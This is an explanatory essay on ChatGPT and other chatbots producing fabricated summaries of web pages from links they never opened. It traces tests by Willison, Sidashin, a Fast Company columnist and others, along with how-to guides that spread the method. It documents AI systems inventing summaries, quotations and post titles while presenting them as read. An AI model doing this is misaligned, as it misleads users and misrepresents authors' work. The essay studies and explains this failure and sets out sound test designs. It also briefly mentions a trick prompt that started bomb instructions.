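Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) looked more closely at individual refusals in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model the company had released in October 2024. The researchers built a simplified copy of the model and divided the copy's internal activity into features, patterns that often correspond to a recognizable concept. They traced how features affected the next word, then checked the results by strengthening or weakening some of them in the original model.

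One question was which sport Michael Batkin plays. The model had no information about anyone with that name. When the researchers gave it the start of a sentence without the conversation format, it guessed pickleball. In a conversation, it apologized and wrote that it could not find a definitive record of him.

The researchers traced the apology to a group of "can't answer" features. The format of a conversation seemed to activate these by default, and features for unfamiliar names strengthened them. When the question was about the basketball player Michael Jordan, features for familiar names and known answers suppressed the "can't answer" group, and the model answered "Basketball". When the researchers deliberately activated the features for known answers in the Batkin question, the model named a seemingly random sport, such as chess.

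The model made a similar mistake without any interference. When asked to name a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, it named a famous paper that he did not write. It declined to answer the same question about Josh Batson, one of the Anthropic researchers. Karpathy's name had weakly activated some features for familiar names and known answers, although the model did not have the right answer. When the researchers suppressed these features strongly enough, the model declined to answer about Karpathy as well.

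The Karpathy reply resembles ChatGPT's summary of the 2021 link. In both cases, a model had learned a lot about a famous person but lacked the fact the user wanted, and it wrote something that suited the person and the subject. The Google Doc reply also fits this pattern, because a document identifier contains no familiar name that could suppress a default refusal.

Familiar names alone can't explain why ChatGPT declined only three of Willison's four invented links, since all four contained Taylor Swift's name and the domain of Ars Technica. Lindsey and colleagues found that the "can't answer" features were also active when the model questioned the premise of a request, as it did in the panda refusals. The refusal of the 2023 link could be another case, with the date as the doubtful premise. But GPT-4 declined the Microsoft link even though "Microsoft", "Windows 11" and "Intel" must all have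 been familiar from its training.

The first few words of a reply may also matter. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes a trick prompt that led Claude to start giving instructions for a bomb. Claude finished its sentence before refusing, partly because of features that promote grammar and consistency. If ChatGPT worked similarly, a reply that began with "The article reports on" would probably have continued as a summary, even if a refusal had been almost as likely at the start.

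Anthropic's method has limits even for Claude. It gave the researchers satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published examples are the successful ones. Unexpectedly, activating the features for unfamiliar names did not make the model decline the question about Jordan, and the researchers often had to change features far beyond their normal strength to see an effect. They concluded that they had found only part of the mechanism.

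ChatGPT also came from a different company, and Willison tested it about a year and a half before Claude 3.5 Haiku came out. Researchers could check whether the mechanism applies to links by giving a model pairs of invented links with the same date and subject, one with a famous name and one with an unknown name. If familiar names suppress refusals, the model should summarize the link with the famous name more often, and its "can't answer" features should be weaker when it does.

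## Real links with a word added, and what a sound test needs

A tester can also change a real link slightly. In late March 2023, a web developer who had believed that ChatGPT could read the day's news added "-sky" to an article's link. No page existed at the new link, but ChatGPT still wrote a summary.

Pixeljets' unsigned post *GPT "summarize this url" prompt is broken, and I fixed it* (2023) describes the test. Pixeljets is a team of two brothers, Anthony and Oleg Sidashin, and Anthony almost certainly wrote the post. Its writer calls ScrapeNinja, a service that collects the content of web pages, his own project, and Anthony does the same in *Anthony Sidashin*, the page that collects his posts.

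### How ChatGPT seemed to read the news

Sidashin had noticed that "please summarize" followed by a link produced a good summary even when the article was only a few hours old. This puzzled him because OpenAI's documentation and ChatGPT itself both gave 2021 as its knowledge cutoff. When he gave ChatGPT a broken link in the same conversation, it detected that something was wrong.

A chatbot with web access should summarize the page at a working link and reject a broken link. According to Pixeljets, the results suggested "a web scraper underneath". Sidashin was fairly sure of this until he checked a summary thoroughly and found that ChatGPT had made it up.

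ChatGPT had refused one of Willison's links earlier that month because it was dated 2023. Sidashin's article was just as new, but its link may not have contained a date, since many news sites leave dates out of their URLs. Without a date, ChatGPT would have had no way to tell that the article was newer than its training data.

### The same-conversation trap

The first link and its summary were still in the conversation when Sidashin sent the broken link, so they could affect ChatGPT's reply. Sidashin thought that ChatGPT had used the earlier messages to work out that the broken link looked bad. It could have done this by comparing the two addresses, without opening either link. A near copy of a link sent straight after the original also suggests a mistake or a test, while the same link sent on its own looks like an ordinary request.

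So he started a new conversation and added what he called an "innocent word" to the link. This time ChatGPT had nothing to compare the link with, and "-sky" did not make it absurd, unlike the secret panda in Willison's link. ChatGPT wrote a polished summary of an article that did not exist.

Sidashin's explanation of the earlier rejection is less certain than this result. He changed the conversation and may also have changed how he altered the link, so either could explain the difference. He could have tested this by sending the same altered link several times in new conversations and several times after the original link. If ChatGPT had rejected it mostly after the original, the earlier messages would have been the likely cause.

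Sidashin was building a newsletter platform that summarized hundreds of articles an hour, and his post promotes a tool he had made for it, which extracts an article's text and sends it to OpenAI's model. His commercial interest is little reason to doubt the result, because anyone with a ChatGPT account could repeat his test in a minute. The fault mattered for a project like his because nobody would have compared hundreds of summaries an hour with the original articles.

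### Why an altered link is persuasive

Wikipedia has illustrated the same fault with a screenshot of ChatGPT summarizing a nonexistent New York Times article from an invented link ending in "chatgpt-prompts-to-avoid-content-filters". The screenshot, from the image library Wikimedia Commons, was still on Wikipedia's page about ChatGPT on September 1, 2025, according to *Run 3 summary* (2025), a report on how fast the page loaded.

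An invented link may not convince someone who has already received a good summary of a real article, because they could accept that ChatGPT makes things up about pages that don't exist and still believe that it read theirs. Willison suggested that they add some words to a URL that ChatGPT seems to have opened, check that the new URL leads nowhere, and ask for a summary again. If the new summary is as good as the first, the first is no longer evidence that ChatGPT opened the page.

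It is important to check that the altered link is dead, because some sites find an article by a number in the URL and ignore the words around it. On those sites, a link with "-sky" added to the slug would still open the original. Even if the link is dead, a chatbot with a search feature can search for the words in it and find the real article. Bing searched for the words in one of Willison's invented links, but told him that the article was not available.

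### Links with no slug

An altered link still contains most of the original slug, so ChatGPT can guess the page's content from it as well as before. An opaque link removes those clues. ChatGPT declined to summarize Willison's opaque Google Doc link, but he reported only one reply and did not post the same text at a readable address for comparison.

YouTube links and links to arXiv, a website for research papers, look like good candidates for such a comparison. Both have drawbacks:

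- The codes of famous videos and the numbers of famous papers often appear beside their titles on other web pages. A model may have learned the pairing in training, in which case a correct answer comes from memory.
- An arXiv number is only partly opaque, because its first four digits give the year and month. A model can combine the date with what it knows about research at the time.
- A YouTube page consists mainly of a video. A chatbot could open the page, receive the title and description but none of the speech, and then write a poor summary. The tester could not tell this from a guess.

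A test can avoid all three problems by using an ordinary page of text whose address is a random string. The request must not reveal the subject either, as "Summarize this article about library budgets" would.

### Building a sound test

A tester who controls a website can design the page as well as the link. Suppose she writes a short news item about a town library that has bought a retired fire engine for $4,317 and plans to turn it into a reading room. She publishes it at two addresses, one with the slug "council-approves-new-parking-charges" and the other with only a random string.

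Before starting, the tester needs to check that a chatbot with web access could open the page. Otherwise she may conclude that a chatbot has no web access when the site has merely blocked it. *Nilay Patel reports a hallucinated ChatGPT summary of his own article* (Willison, 2024) traces one invented summary to a news site's robots.txt file, which blocked a version of ChatGPT that could browse.

The test then has six parts.

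1. She publishes the page on the day of the test, after the model's training cutoff. The model cannot have learned the text in training, which rules out memory. It does not rule out guessing, since a new article on a familiar subject can be easy to guess.

2. She starts a new conversation for every request. This rules out hints from earlier messages, including the comparison that may have misled Sidashin. Later versions of ChatGPT can also recall old conversations, so she turns that feature off.

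3. She asks for a summary of the page with the misleading slug. With an honest slug, a good guess and a real summary can look alike. Here a chatbot that guesses from the link will write about parking charges, while one that has read the page will write about a fire engine.

4. She sends the opaque link, which leads to the same text. A correct summary cannot come from the words in the link, because there are none. This link also helps her interpret a refusal of the other one. A chatbot that reads pages might object to a slug that contradicts the article, but it would have no such reason to refuse the random address.

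5. She repeats each request many times, because one reply may be a fluke. If a chatbot fabricates a summary on one try in five, it will get through five tries without doing so about 33% of the time (0.8^5). The chance that it gets through twenty is about 1% (0.8^20).

6. She asks what price the article gives. The answer is in the text but not in either link, and the model has no good way to guess it. If she asked what the library paid for its fire engine, her question would reveal the subject, and the chatbot could build a believable answer around it.

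She can add an altered link, as Sidashin did, to see how the chatbot handles a missing page. The table shows what to expect in each case.

| Request | A chatbot that reads the page | A chatbot that guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Summarize the page with the misleading slug | Describes the library's fire engine | Describes new parking charges, or declines |
| Summarize the page with the opaque link | Describes the library's fire engine | Declines, or describes something unrelated |
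| Summarize an altered link that leads nowhere | Reports that it could not find the page | Describes new parking charges, or declines |
| State the price in the article | $4,317 | Gives another figure, or declines |

Every row of the last column includes declining, so a refusal is weak evidence here, as it was with Willison's panda links. A correct description of the fire engine is hard to explain unless the chatbot received the text.

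She can also check her website's log, which normally records each request for a page. If a visit appears just after she sends the link, something probably fetched the page for the chatbot. An empty log is weaker evidence that the chatbot never read the page. A Microsoft executive whom Willison quotes explained that Bing read the latest copy of a page in its search index and made "No live HTTP requests", so it could have summarized a page correctly without visiting it at that moment.

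### How much a correct detail proves

Most users cannot plant a price in an article, because the page they want summarized is someone else's. To judge whether the chatbot read it, they can compare the summary's claims with the page, but some claims are much better evidence than others.

The numbers in this example are hypothetical. A generic claim, such as that angry fans want their money back, would fit most articles on the subject. Suppose such a claim is correct 95% of the time if the chatbot read the page and 60% if it guessed. For a specific detail, such as the number of fans who complained, suppose the figures are 90% and 1%.

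Each result changes the odds that the chatbot read the page, as a refusal did in Willison's test. The odds are multiplied by the probability of the result if the chatbot read the page, divided by its probability if it didn't. That is 0.95/0.60, or about 1.6, for a correct generic claim, and 0.90/0.01, or 90, for a correct specific detail. The table shows the effect for someone who starts by putting the chance that it read the page at 50%, and for someone who starts at 10%.

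| What the user finds | Ratio | Belief that it read the page, starting from 50% | Starting from 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| A generic claim is correct | 1.6 | 61% | 15% |
| A specific detail is correct | 90 | 99% | 91% |
| A generic claim is wrong | 0.125 | 11% | 1% |
| A specific detail is wrong | 0.10 | 9% | 1% |

The correct generic claim barely changes either person's mind, but the correct detail persuades even the skeptic. A wrong generic claim is also informative, because a chatbot that has read an article should rarely get its main point wrong. So Sidashin's fact-checking could change his mind even though the summaries had looked good to him.

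Ten correct generic claims may be little more evidence than one if they all come from the same slug, because they are not independent. Once a model has correctly guessed that an article is about refunds for a canceled concert, it will probably also be right that fans were disappointed, had bought tickets and complained online. If the ten claims were independent, together they would multiply the odds by about 99, slightly more than the one specific detail does.

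A claim can also look specific but be easy to guess. CTRL correctly guessed the names of Obama and Cameron, so those names would have been poor evidence of reading. A better detail has many equally plausible values, as an exact sum of money or the name of a local resident with no public profile does. It should also come from the body of the article, because headlines and opening sentences often appear in search results and on social media, where a chatbot with a search feature could find them without opening the page.

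A wrong detail does not prove that a chatbot guessed, because models also make mistakes about text they have received. In an example from the GDELT Project's *Hallucination In Summarization*, ChatGPT summarized an American evening news broadcast. The broadcast reported a Chinese balloon over the United States, and no action had yet been taken against it. ChatGPT wrote that China had shot down an American balloon the week before. It also added details, with British spellings, that resembled British newspaper coverage from 2021. When the GDELT Project repeated its prompts to see whether the error would recur, one of the new replies correctly mentioned a suspected Chinese spy balloon over the US.

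ChatGPT must have had the text of the broadcast, because the balloon story was newer than its training data. A user who checked only the sentence about the shootdown might have decided that ChatGPT had received no text. The example above allows for mistakes like this by assuming that a chatbot that read the page has a 10% chance of getting a detail wrong. If chatbots make such mistakes more often, a wrong detail is weaker evidence of guessing, and the user should check several unrelated details.

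## Writers who checked summaries of their own articles

A user has to read a web page to check a chatbot's summary of it, unless they wrote the page and already know what it says. In early 2023, a technology columnist at the business magazine Fast Company gave ChatGPT links to his five most recent articles and asked for summaries. All five included things he had not written.

The columnist, probably Doug Aamoth, described the test in Fast Company's *This ChatGPT feature has huge potential*. Aamoth seems likely because one of the five articles recommended sites with free Zoom backgrounds, a subject he had covered for the magazine in 2022 in *Find the Best Free Zoom Backgrounds*. The date is approximate. Another of the five, Fast Company's *3 free ChatGPT Chrome extensions to make you more productive*, calls Google's chatbot "impending", which suggests it was written before Google opened Bard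 to the public in March 2023. At that time almost nobody had a version of ChatGPT that could browse.

The columnist had asked ChatGPT what it could do, and its list included summarizing. He read many articles and white papers for work and hoped summaries would help him decide which were worth reading. He typed "summarize this" and pasted in links. The first summary looked "believable enough". He began to doubt the summaries only when he read them closely, and he used his own articles to show readers how inaccurate they were.

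### Five summaries compared with the articles

| Headline | What the headline reveals | What the summary got right | What the summary got wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 free ChatGPT Chrome extensions to make you more productive | The kind of product, the number of items and their purpose | Almost nothing | Gave the number as five, named two extensions that were not in the article and left out all three that were |
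| Phishing scams are getting more devious. Here's how to outwit them | The subject, and that the article gives advice | Two of three pieces of advice | Described malware sent by email; the article was about a phony invoice with a fake customer service number |
| YouTube TV is great—and these 4 hidden features make it even better | The service and the number of features | A few tips at most | Gave too many tips, most of them wrong, and left out much of the article |
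| These 4 sites offer the best free Zoom video backgrounds | The subject and the number of sites | Nearly all of the first three sentences | Added advice to choose suitable backgrounds for professional calls |
| The iPhone's white noise machine and other fun, little-known features | The subject and one of the features | Two features | Added four features and left out three |

The columnist did not reprint the summaries, so the last two columns rely on his short descriptions. He chose his five most recent articles, which makes it less likely that he picked out the worst failures.

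The summary of the extensions article is the strongest evidence that ChatGPT had not received the pages. The article is short, and each of its three main headings names an extension: ChatGPT Writer, which drafts replies to emails; ChatGPT for Google, which puts an answer beside the search results; and Engage AI, which writes comments on LinkedIn posts. If ChatGPT had been given this text, it might have misdescribed what one of them does, but it would have been very unlikely to miss all three and name two others, as the summary did.

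### Did accuracy follow the link?

If ChatGPT was guessing, it should have done well on anything that appeared in the link, reasonably well on points that most articles about the subject share, and badly on choices that only the columnist could have made.

Most of the results are consistent with guessing. Advice about phishing varies little from one article to the next, and ChatGPT got two of the three pieces right. The columnist had chosen his own example of a scam, and ChatGPT replaced it with a more familiar kind. The iPhone summary listed six features, two of which were in the article. The columnist did not identify the two, but if one was the white noise machine, ChatGPT may have inferred it from the link. It would then have guessed only one of the other five correctly. Writers recommend the same iPhone tricks repeatedly, so one correct guess is not surprising.

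Three headlines state how many items the article covers, and ChatGPT gave too many for two of them, the ones about Chrome extensions and YouTube TV. A Fast Company link can contain much less than the headline. The link to Aamoth's 2022 article, for example, has an identification number and the slug "best-free-zoom-backgrounds". If the links in the test were similar, they did not include the number of extensions (three) or features (four). A chatbot that had opened the pages would have received those numbers in the headlines, so the errors are further evidence that ChatGPT was working from the links alone. The columnist did not print the links, so this explanation is unconfirmed.

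If his counts are complete, the iPhone summary was also too long, listing six features when the article had five. ChatGPT may have been writing lists of a typical length for this kind of article.

The link alone cannot fully explain the results, though. The headline about extensions is about as informative as the one about Zoom backgrounds, yet the summary of the extensions article was almost entirely wrong, while the summary of the Zoom article began well. ChatGPT's training data probably explains much of this difference. Zoom backgrounds became popular in 2020, so the model could have learned a lot about them before its cutoff in 2021. ChatGPT did not launch until November 2022, so its training data could hardly have included any Chrome extensions built on it.

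Five articles are too few to separate the effect of the link from the effect of what the model knew about the subject. The articles differ in both, and the columnist reported only one summary of each. His descriptions of the summaries are also hard to compare. The first three sentences of the summary about Zoom backgrounds may have done little more than restate the subject. If so, that summary was not much more accurate than the one about extensions.

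Some correct names, like Obama and Cameron in CTRL's article, would have been poor evidence that a chatbot had read the page. Aamoth's 2022 article recommends Pexels, Unsplash and Canva, three popular sites that a model could easily guess. The later headline refers to four sites, so the two texts were probably not identical. The 2022 article also opens with a coworker's remark about two pictures of deer on Aamoth's wall, which no model could guess from a link about Zoom backgrounds.

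### Why the columnist blamed ChatGPT's reading

The columnist attributed the errors to "content freshness, AI tuning, and basic reading", and ended by writing that the next step was to teach ChatGPT how to read. He never concluded that ChatGPT had not opened his articles.

He also asked ChatGPT to summarize some books, without giving it links, and found these summaries better. Its summary of *First Blood*, David Morrell's novel about the veteran John Rambo, was flawless until the last sentence, which left Rambo in a jail cell. In the novel he dies. The film suggests that he will go to jail but does not end in a cell, and its sequel opens with him in a prison camp, so ChatGPT may have mixed up the book and the films.

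The columnist reasoned that ChatGPT had probably learned from hundreds of summaries of such books. He suspected that when given a title, it put together something plausible from what it knew about Rambo, and that it had done the same with his articles on iPhones and YouTube TV. This describes a fabricated summary well, but he took it as a sign that ChatGPT read badly, although it had never received the text of his articles.

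He was partly right about freshness, because the articles were too recent to be in ChatGPT's training data. But their age would not have mattered if ChatGPT had received the text. Tuning is a vaguer explanation, though more training might have made ChatGPT decline when given only a link.

He could have tested his third explanation by pasting in the text of one article. A good summary would have ruled out poor reading as the main problem and suggested that the link was the cause. It would also have given him the summary he wanted. Instead, he decided that the feature would not save him any time. If his explanation was right, ChatGPT might also do better with links to older articles, which could lead readers to trust summaries of pages that it had not opened either.

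His mistake is understandable. ChatGPT had told him that it could summarize, which was true for text in the prompt. It accepted every kind of link he tried, and he concluded that it could "even handle links to PDFs". In his account, it never said that it could not open a page. Each reply looked like a poor attempt at the task, so it was natural to assume that ChatGPT had read the page badly.

### Two later cases with browsing

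The chatbot in the Fast Company test had no web access. ChatGPT had a browsing feature by May 2024, but it still invented a summary of an article by Nilay Patel, the editor of the technology site The Verge. Patel pasted in a link to the article, and the GPT-4o model replied with details that he had not written. Willison found that The Verge's robots.txt file disallowed ChatGPT's browser across the whole site, so the model did not have the article. He pointed out that ChatGPT should have replied that it could not access the page. Patel's case is in one way more troubling than the columnist's, because a user who knew that ChatGPT could browse, and who might have just received accurate summaries of pages on other sites, had good reason to believe the summary.

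The writer Amanda Guinzburg (2025) published unedited screenshots of a longer exchange with ChatGPT as *Diabolus Ex Machina*. She wanted help choosing which of her essays to link in a letter to a literary agent. ChatGPT's search feature was open to everyone by then, but it is unclear whether ChatGPT used it in her conversation. According to a blogger who reposted part of the piece, she began to wonder whether ChatGPT was reading the essays, because it quoted lines she had not written and acted as if it had opened links that did not work. The broken links had the same effect as a deliberately altered link, since nobody could have read an essay there. As the author, Guinzburg was unusually well placed to notice the false quotations, whereas an agent who received the same comments would have had no reason to doubt that the lines were hers. She compared the experience to an episode of *Black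 Mirror*, a television series about technology going wrong.

### What an author can notice

Even if an ordinary reader can tell that a summary makes sense and that its claims are true, it may not match the article. The columnist considered ChatGPT's suggestions about suitable backgrounds for professional calls "decent advice", and a fact-checker would have found nothing wrong with them, but he knew that ChatGPT had invented them because he had not written them.

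Omissions are even harder for an ordinary reader to notice. Someone who read the iPhone summary would have seen six features and had no way of knowing that the article described three others. The columnist could see what was missing because he remembered the article.

Authors can also recognize titles that do not sound like their own. Tax Research UK's *Chat GPT a word of warning* (2025) reports that in June 2025 the blog's writer asked ChatGPT to find one of his old posts and list ten others on the same theme, with their web addresses. Some of the titles did not seem like his because "the construction just felt wrong". He checked three of them, and none existed. ChatGPT had supplied exact titles and links with dates in them, which would probably have convinced another reader.

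People who have seen other people's examples may still underestimate the problem. Herb Lin, a specialist in cybersecurity policy, writes in *Errors From ChatGPT* that he had thought the false information might be minor and the answers more or less correct. He realized how large the errors were only after he asked ChatGPT about his own professional record, including his views on phishing. His questions did not involve links, but like the columnist, he could judge the answers without looking anything up.

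This advantage depends on memory, which can fail. InsideHook's *ChatGPT Has Been Making Up Fake Articles by "The Guardian"* reports that someone asked a Guardian journalist about an article the journalist could not remember writing. It was on a subject the journalist had covered, and only a search showed that ChatGPT had made it up. Chris Moran, the newspaper's head of editorial innovation, said the article had seemed believable even to the person who "absolutely hadn't written it". The Fast Company columnist had an easier task because his five articles were recent. A writer with hundreds of old articles might accept an invented summary of one, especially if it repeated opinions the writer still held.

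### Why people who want a summary rarely catch the errors

Most people ask for a summary because they haven't read the article and don't want to. Mollman (2023), in *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman loves that ChatGPT means he doesn’t have to*, reports that Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, liked ChatGPT because it spared him from reading whole articles, and that he called its summaries "absolutely huge for me". A summary can save time whether the model has the article's text or only a link, but users who don't read the article give up the easiest way to find out that the model had only a link.

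A user who reads a ten-minute article to check its summary spends the ten minutes the summary was meant to save, plus the time spent reading the summary. The columnist had written the articles himself, so he could check all five summaries in very little time.

Errors also go unnoticed because many users, like the columnist, use summaries to decide whether an article is worth reading. If an invented summary makes the article sound dull, they skip it and never learn that it was about something else. They are more likely to discover a mistake when the summary interests them enough to open the page.

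Suppose someone receives 100 fabricated summaries, opens the article after 20 of them, and notices the problem in half of those. If she assumes the other 90 summaries were accurate, she will think ChatGPT fails 10% of the time, when it failed every time. An author who checks every summary would not make this mistake.

Some checks are much quicker than reading the whole article. In the extensions case, a user could have opened the page and seen at once that the headline mentioned three extensions, while the summary mentioned five. Searching the page for either name in the summary would have found nothing. These checks would not have helped much with the Zoom summary, because the invented advice was general and the page could have expressed the same idea in other words.

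If a summary quotes the article, the user can also paste the quotation into a search engine. Two writers for the Columbia Journalism Review, quoted in Nieman Lab's *What We’re Reading*, note that Google and Bing typically highlight an exact match or show that there are no results. If a chatbot invented a line and attributed it to Guinzburg, the search should not find it in her essays. A lack of results is weaker evidence of invention when the article is new or paywalled, because the search engine may not have its full text.

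## How-to guides that told readers to paste a link

The Fast Company columnist tried ChatGPT's summaries of web pages and decided they would not save him time, but other technology writers recommended them. In early April 2023, ZDNET's *How to use ChatGPT to summarize a book, article, or research paper* told readers to type "TLDR:", short for "too long, didn't read", followed by a link to a news article. Tom's Guide's *How to use ChatGPT to summarize an article* and Digital Trends' *How to use ChatGPT to summarize a book or article* gave similar instructions. Lau (2024) did too in *How to use ChatGPT to summarize an article*, a guide for the software company Zapier, but by then some versions of ChatGPT could open web pages.

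The guides probably did not start the belief that ChatGPT could access URLs, which Willison had already called "a really common misconception" on March 10, 2023.

| Guide | Date | Instruction | Version meant | Could it open the page? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZDNET, first version | By April 5, 2023 | Type "TLDR:" and paste a link | Ordinary ChatGPT | No |
| ZDNET, second version | By April 28, 2023 | The same, with a warning that results vary | Ordinary ChatGPT | No |
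| ZDNET, third version | Undated | Do not paste a link | Ordinary ChatGPT | No, as the guide states |
| Tom's Guide | Undated, probably early 2023 | Type "TLDR" and paste a link | A free ChatGPT account, or Bing | ChatGPT no, Bing yes |
| Digital Trends | Undated, probably spring 2023 | Ask for a summary and paste a link | Any ChatGPT account | No |
| Zapier | July 24, 2024 (first published May 2023) | Paste a link, or the full text when using GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 and later models | Usually |

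The two estimated dates come from details in the guides. Tom's Guide warned that readers might not have access to the new Bing yet, which fits the months when Microsoft was admitting people from a waitlist. The Digital Trends guide uses an article about ChatGPT plugins as its example, and OpenAI announced those on March 23, 2023. The guide does not mention browsing, although Digital Trends' *These 2 new ChatGPT features are about to change everything* (2023) reported in May that Plus subscribers would soon have it. Readers with free accounts had no browsing until May 2024, so the exact dates matter little for them.

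### ZDNET's three versions

Sidashin criticized the first version of ZDNET's guide, by Jada Jones, on April 5, soon after his "-sky" test. He objected to the "TLDR:" prompt and to a claim that users could upload a PDF, which only some early testers could do at the time. OpenAI began rolling out file uploads to all Plus subscribers that July, as part of Code Interpreter. Sidashin tried to comment on the article but could not sign up. ZDNET revised the guide within weeks, though there is no evidence that he was the reason.

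Hi-Network's copy, *How to use ChatGPT to summarize a book, article, or research paper* (2023), appears to preserve the second version. Jones kept the "TLDR:" instruction but now called the method "a hit or miss". ChatGPT sometimes gave a "seemingly accurate" summary, and sometimes made things up or replied that it could not access the internet. She recommended reading the whole article first, and said pasting in its text was more reliable but more tedious.

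This was better advice, but "hit or miss" suggests that ChatGPT sometimes opened the page. In fact the good summaries were guesses too.

Jones included screenshots of an accurate summary and an inaccurate one. She had read the first article in full and judged its summary accurate. The second was her own article about Lemon8, an app from TikTok's parent company, ByteDance. ChatGPT seems to have described a TikTok trend instead, which Jones said might exist but was not what the article was about. She presented this as a problem with articles containing information from after 2021, but the main problem, as in the Fast Company test, was that ChatGPT had not received the text.

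In the third version, ZDNET told readers that they could not paste a URL into ChatGPT, and that if they did, it would reply that it could not access websites. The first claim was right for ordinary ChatGPT, but the second could mislead readers. ChatGPT often wrote a summary instead of refusing, and a reader who got one might have concluded that their version could open pages. The Lemon8 example, still on the page, shows that ChatGPT did not always refuse.

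The new instructions had another weakness. Jones suggested that someone writing about twins and marriage ask ChatGPT how twin relationships affect marriages. ChatGPT can answer that with general information, without being given a research paper. She did warn that readers would still have to read key points of the research, and suggested pasting in difficult passages.

ZDNET promises on the page to "correct or clarify" articles that contain errors. In its editor's note, ZDNET said only that it had "added additional context" to the step about URLs. A reader who had followed the first version would not learn from this note that the method had never worked.

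### Mistaken assurances in two other guides

Tom's Guide told readers that the chatbot could skim an article much faster than they could. It also assured them that an AI summary "won't have altered the information at all", so any inaccuracy would come from the original article. This assurance gave readers a reason not to check the summary. The page has no correction.

The guide gave the same steps for ChatGPT and Bing. Bing had web access, so someone could have tried the method there, gotten a real summary, and reasonably expected the same from ChatGPT.

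Anita George was more cautious in her Digital Trends guide. She warned that ChatGPT made factual errors and firmly recommended reading the article as well. But she did not tell readers that ChatGPT would never open the article, and summarizing an article from a link seemed to her "even easier" than summarizing a book.

While preparing the same guide, George had caught ChatGPT inventing a book. When she asked about *Spare*, the memoir Prince Harry published in January 2023, it replied that no such book existed and recommended another of his, *The Me You Can't See: A Memoir*. She knew of a 2021 documentary series with a similar name, but no such book. She attributed ChatGPT's denial that *Spare* existed to its training cutoff.

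Her example article should have had the same problem, since it covered news from 2023. But its slug, "chatgpt-is-getting-internet-access-with-plugins", contained the main point. The link had no date, so it gave ChatGPT less reason to object than a memoir it had no information about. The words "is getting" were also a clue for George that ChatGPT did not generally have internet access yet.

### Zapier's guide after browsing arrived

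By July 2024, many users had a version of ChatGPT that could open pages, so pasting a link was reasonable advice. In the detailed steps, Lau told people whose ChatGPT still ran on GPT-3.5 to paste the full text. Lau left this out of the short version at the top of the guide, so someone who read only that version could still have sent a link to a model that could not open it.

Lau also wrote that only paying users could have websites summarized, but by then free users could do this with GPT-4o. The instructions imply that GPT-4o mini, a smaller model released six days earlier, could also open links. This may have been wrong, because OpenAI did not mention browsing in its release note for that model.

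Readers were also warned that ChatGPT could not summarize pages that required a subscription. The warning was correct, but ChatGPT might have invented a summary anyway, as GPT-4o did with Nilay Patel's article.

The test page in Zapier's guide was Wikipedia's article on the last episode of the television comedy *The Good Place*. ChatGPT's first summary was vague, but Lau had limited it to 125 characters, or about twenty words. ChatGPT later listed what happened to each main character. The episode aired in January 2020, so those details could have come from its training data.

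Zapier first published the guide in May 2023, while browsing was rolling out to Plus subscribers. The instructions may have been different then, so the 2024 text isn't evidence that Zapier gave bad advice in 2023.

### Why the method seemed to work

A writer who tried these instructions would usually have received a summary on the right subject and, like Sidashin at first, might also have seen ChatGPT reject a broken link. Someone on a deadline could reasonably have taken that as confirmation that ChatGPT was opening the pages.

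Well-known examples made the method look even better. MakeUseOf recommended giving ChatGPT the URL of an online PDF, and demonstrated by asking for a summary of the first four sections of Article One from a government copy of the US Constitution. A model trained on many discussions of the Constitution can summarize those sections well without opening the PDF. A town council's latest budget would have been a much harder test.

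Lau suggested clicking a button to regenerate an unsatisfactory reply, but this could also hide the problem. Suppose a model without web access refuses to summarize a certain link half the time and fabricates a summary the other half. Someone who asks up to three times will get a fabricated summary 87.5% of the time (1 − 0.5^3). They may dismiss the refusals as glitches and keep the summary, even though the refusals were the accurate replies.

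Writers who noticed errors could explain them without doubting that ChatGPT had read the page. Microsoft's *Using ChatGPT for summarizing and paraphrasing text* (2023) advised readers to type "summarize this" and include a link or the full text. It warned that ChatGPT might draw on "its entire bank of knowledge rather than the text itself", and that summaries of new articles were more likely to be false. This describes well what happens when a model has only a link, but Microsoft presented it as trouble getting ChatGPT to focus. Microsoft updated the page in August 2024, and some of this wording may date from then.

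It was easy to find out that ChatGPT had no internet connection. OpenAI's help page stated this, and BGR's *How To Make ChatGPT Summarize A Book* repeated it.

### How the advice spread

Other sites repeated the instructions. RAAF Runway, a Royal Australian Air Force website, summarized Jones's article for people who deal with large amounts of complicated text. It told them to paste in the URL and said ChatGPT could summarize any text, "no matter the date". The page is undated, but it mentions none of ZDNET's later warnings, so it probably reflects the article's first version. It lists ZDNET's credibility rating as high, which would have made the advice more convincing.

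GeeksforGeeks' *How to Use ChatGPT to Summarize an Article* (2023) described entering "TLDR" and a link as the quickest and easiest method, and suggested pasting the text only if there was no link. The site last updated the guide on September 1, 2023, when ChatGPT's browsing was switched off even for paying users.

Parts of that guide closely resemble Lau's. Both open with a confession about reading up on a series before watching it, then call ChatGPT's summaries hit or miss and mention the many hours spent working out what helps. Zapier's guide came out first, in May 2023, so the GeeksforGeeks writer may have borrowed from it. If guides drew on one another, seeing the same advice on several sites was weaker evidence for it than it seemed.

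ZDNET corrected its guide by dropping the "TLDR:" instruction, but Hi-Network's copy still had it on a page with a 2024 copyright notice.

No one knows how many people followed any of these instructions, or whether anyone was harmed as a result. The air force page shows that someone thought the advice was worth sharing, but not that any of its readers used it.

### Confused users on two forums

Users reached the same mistaken conclusion on their own. In the OpenAI forum thread *Summarize PDF worked*, someone reported that asking ChatGPT to summarize a PDF from its link had gone "very well" for a couple of days. Then ChatGPT started replying that it could not open websites or files, and the user asked what had happened. ChatGPT had probably been guessing at the contents before it began declining, though to the user it looked as if a feature had broken.

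Another user gave this explanation and said the earlier summaries came from the words in the link or previous messages in the chat. A third replied, "Not true," and said ChatGPT had summarized a philosophy textbook of more than 400 pages, chapter by chapter, from a public link.

The book's length is a reason to doubt that ChatGPT read it. According to GeeksforGeeks, the free model could handle about 3,000 words at a time in 2023, and GPT-4 about twice as many. At 300 words a page, the book's 400 pages come to 120,000 words, 40 times the free model's limit and 20 times GPT-4's. A program could have fed the book to the model in pieces, but ordinary ChatGPT had no such program for links. ChatGPT could have learned the chapter titles of a public textbook in training, or guessed them, since introductions to philosophy tend to cover the same subjects. The user did not mention comparing the summary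 with the book.

Even after ChatGPT gained browsing, asking it about its own web access did not reliably settle such arguments. In another thread, *ChatGPT Plus not accessing the internet*, a user pointed out that the model's training data ended in April 2023 and so contained almost nothing about the browsing feature.

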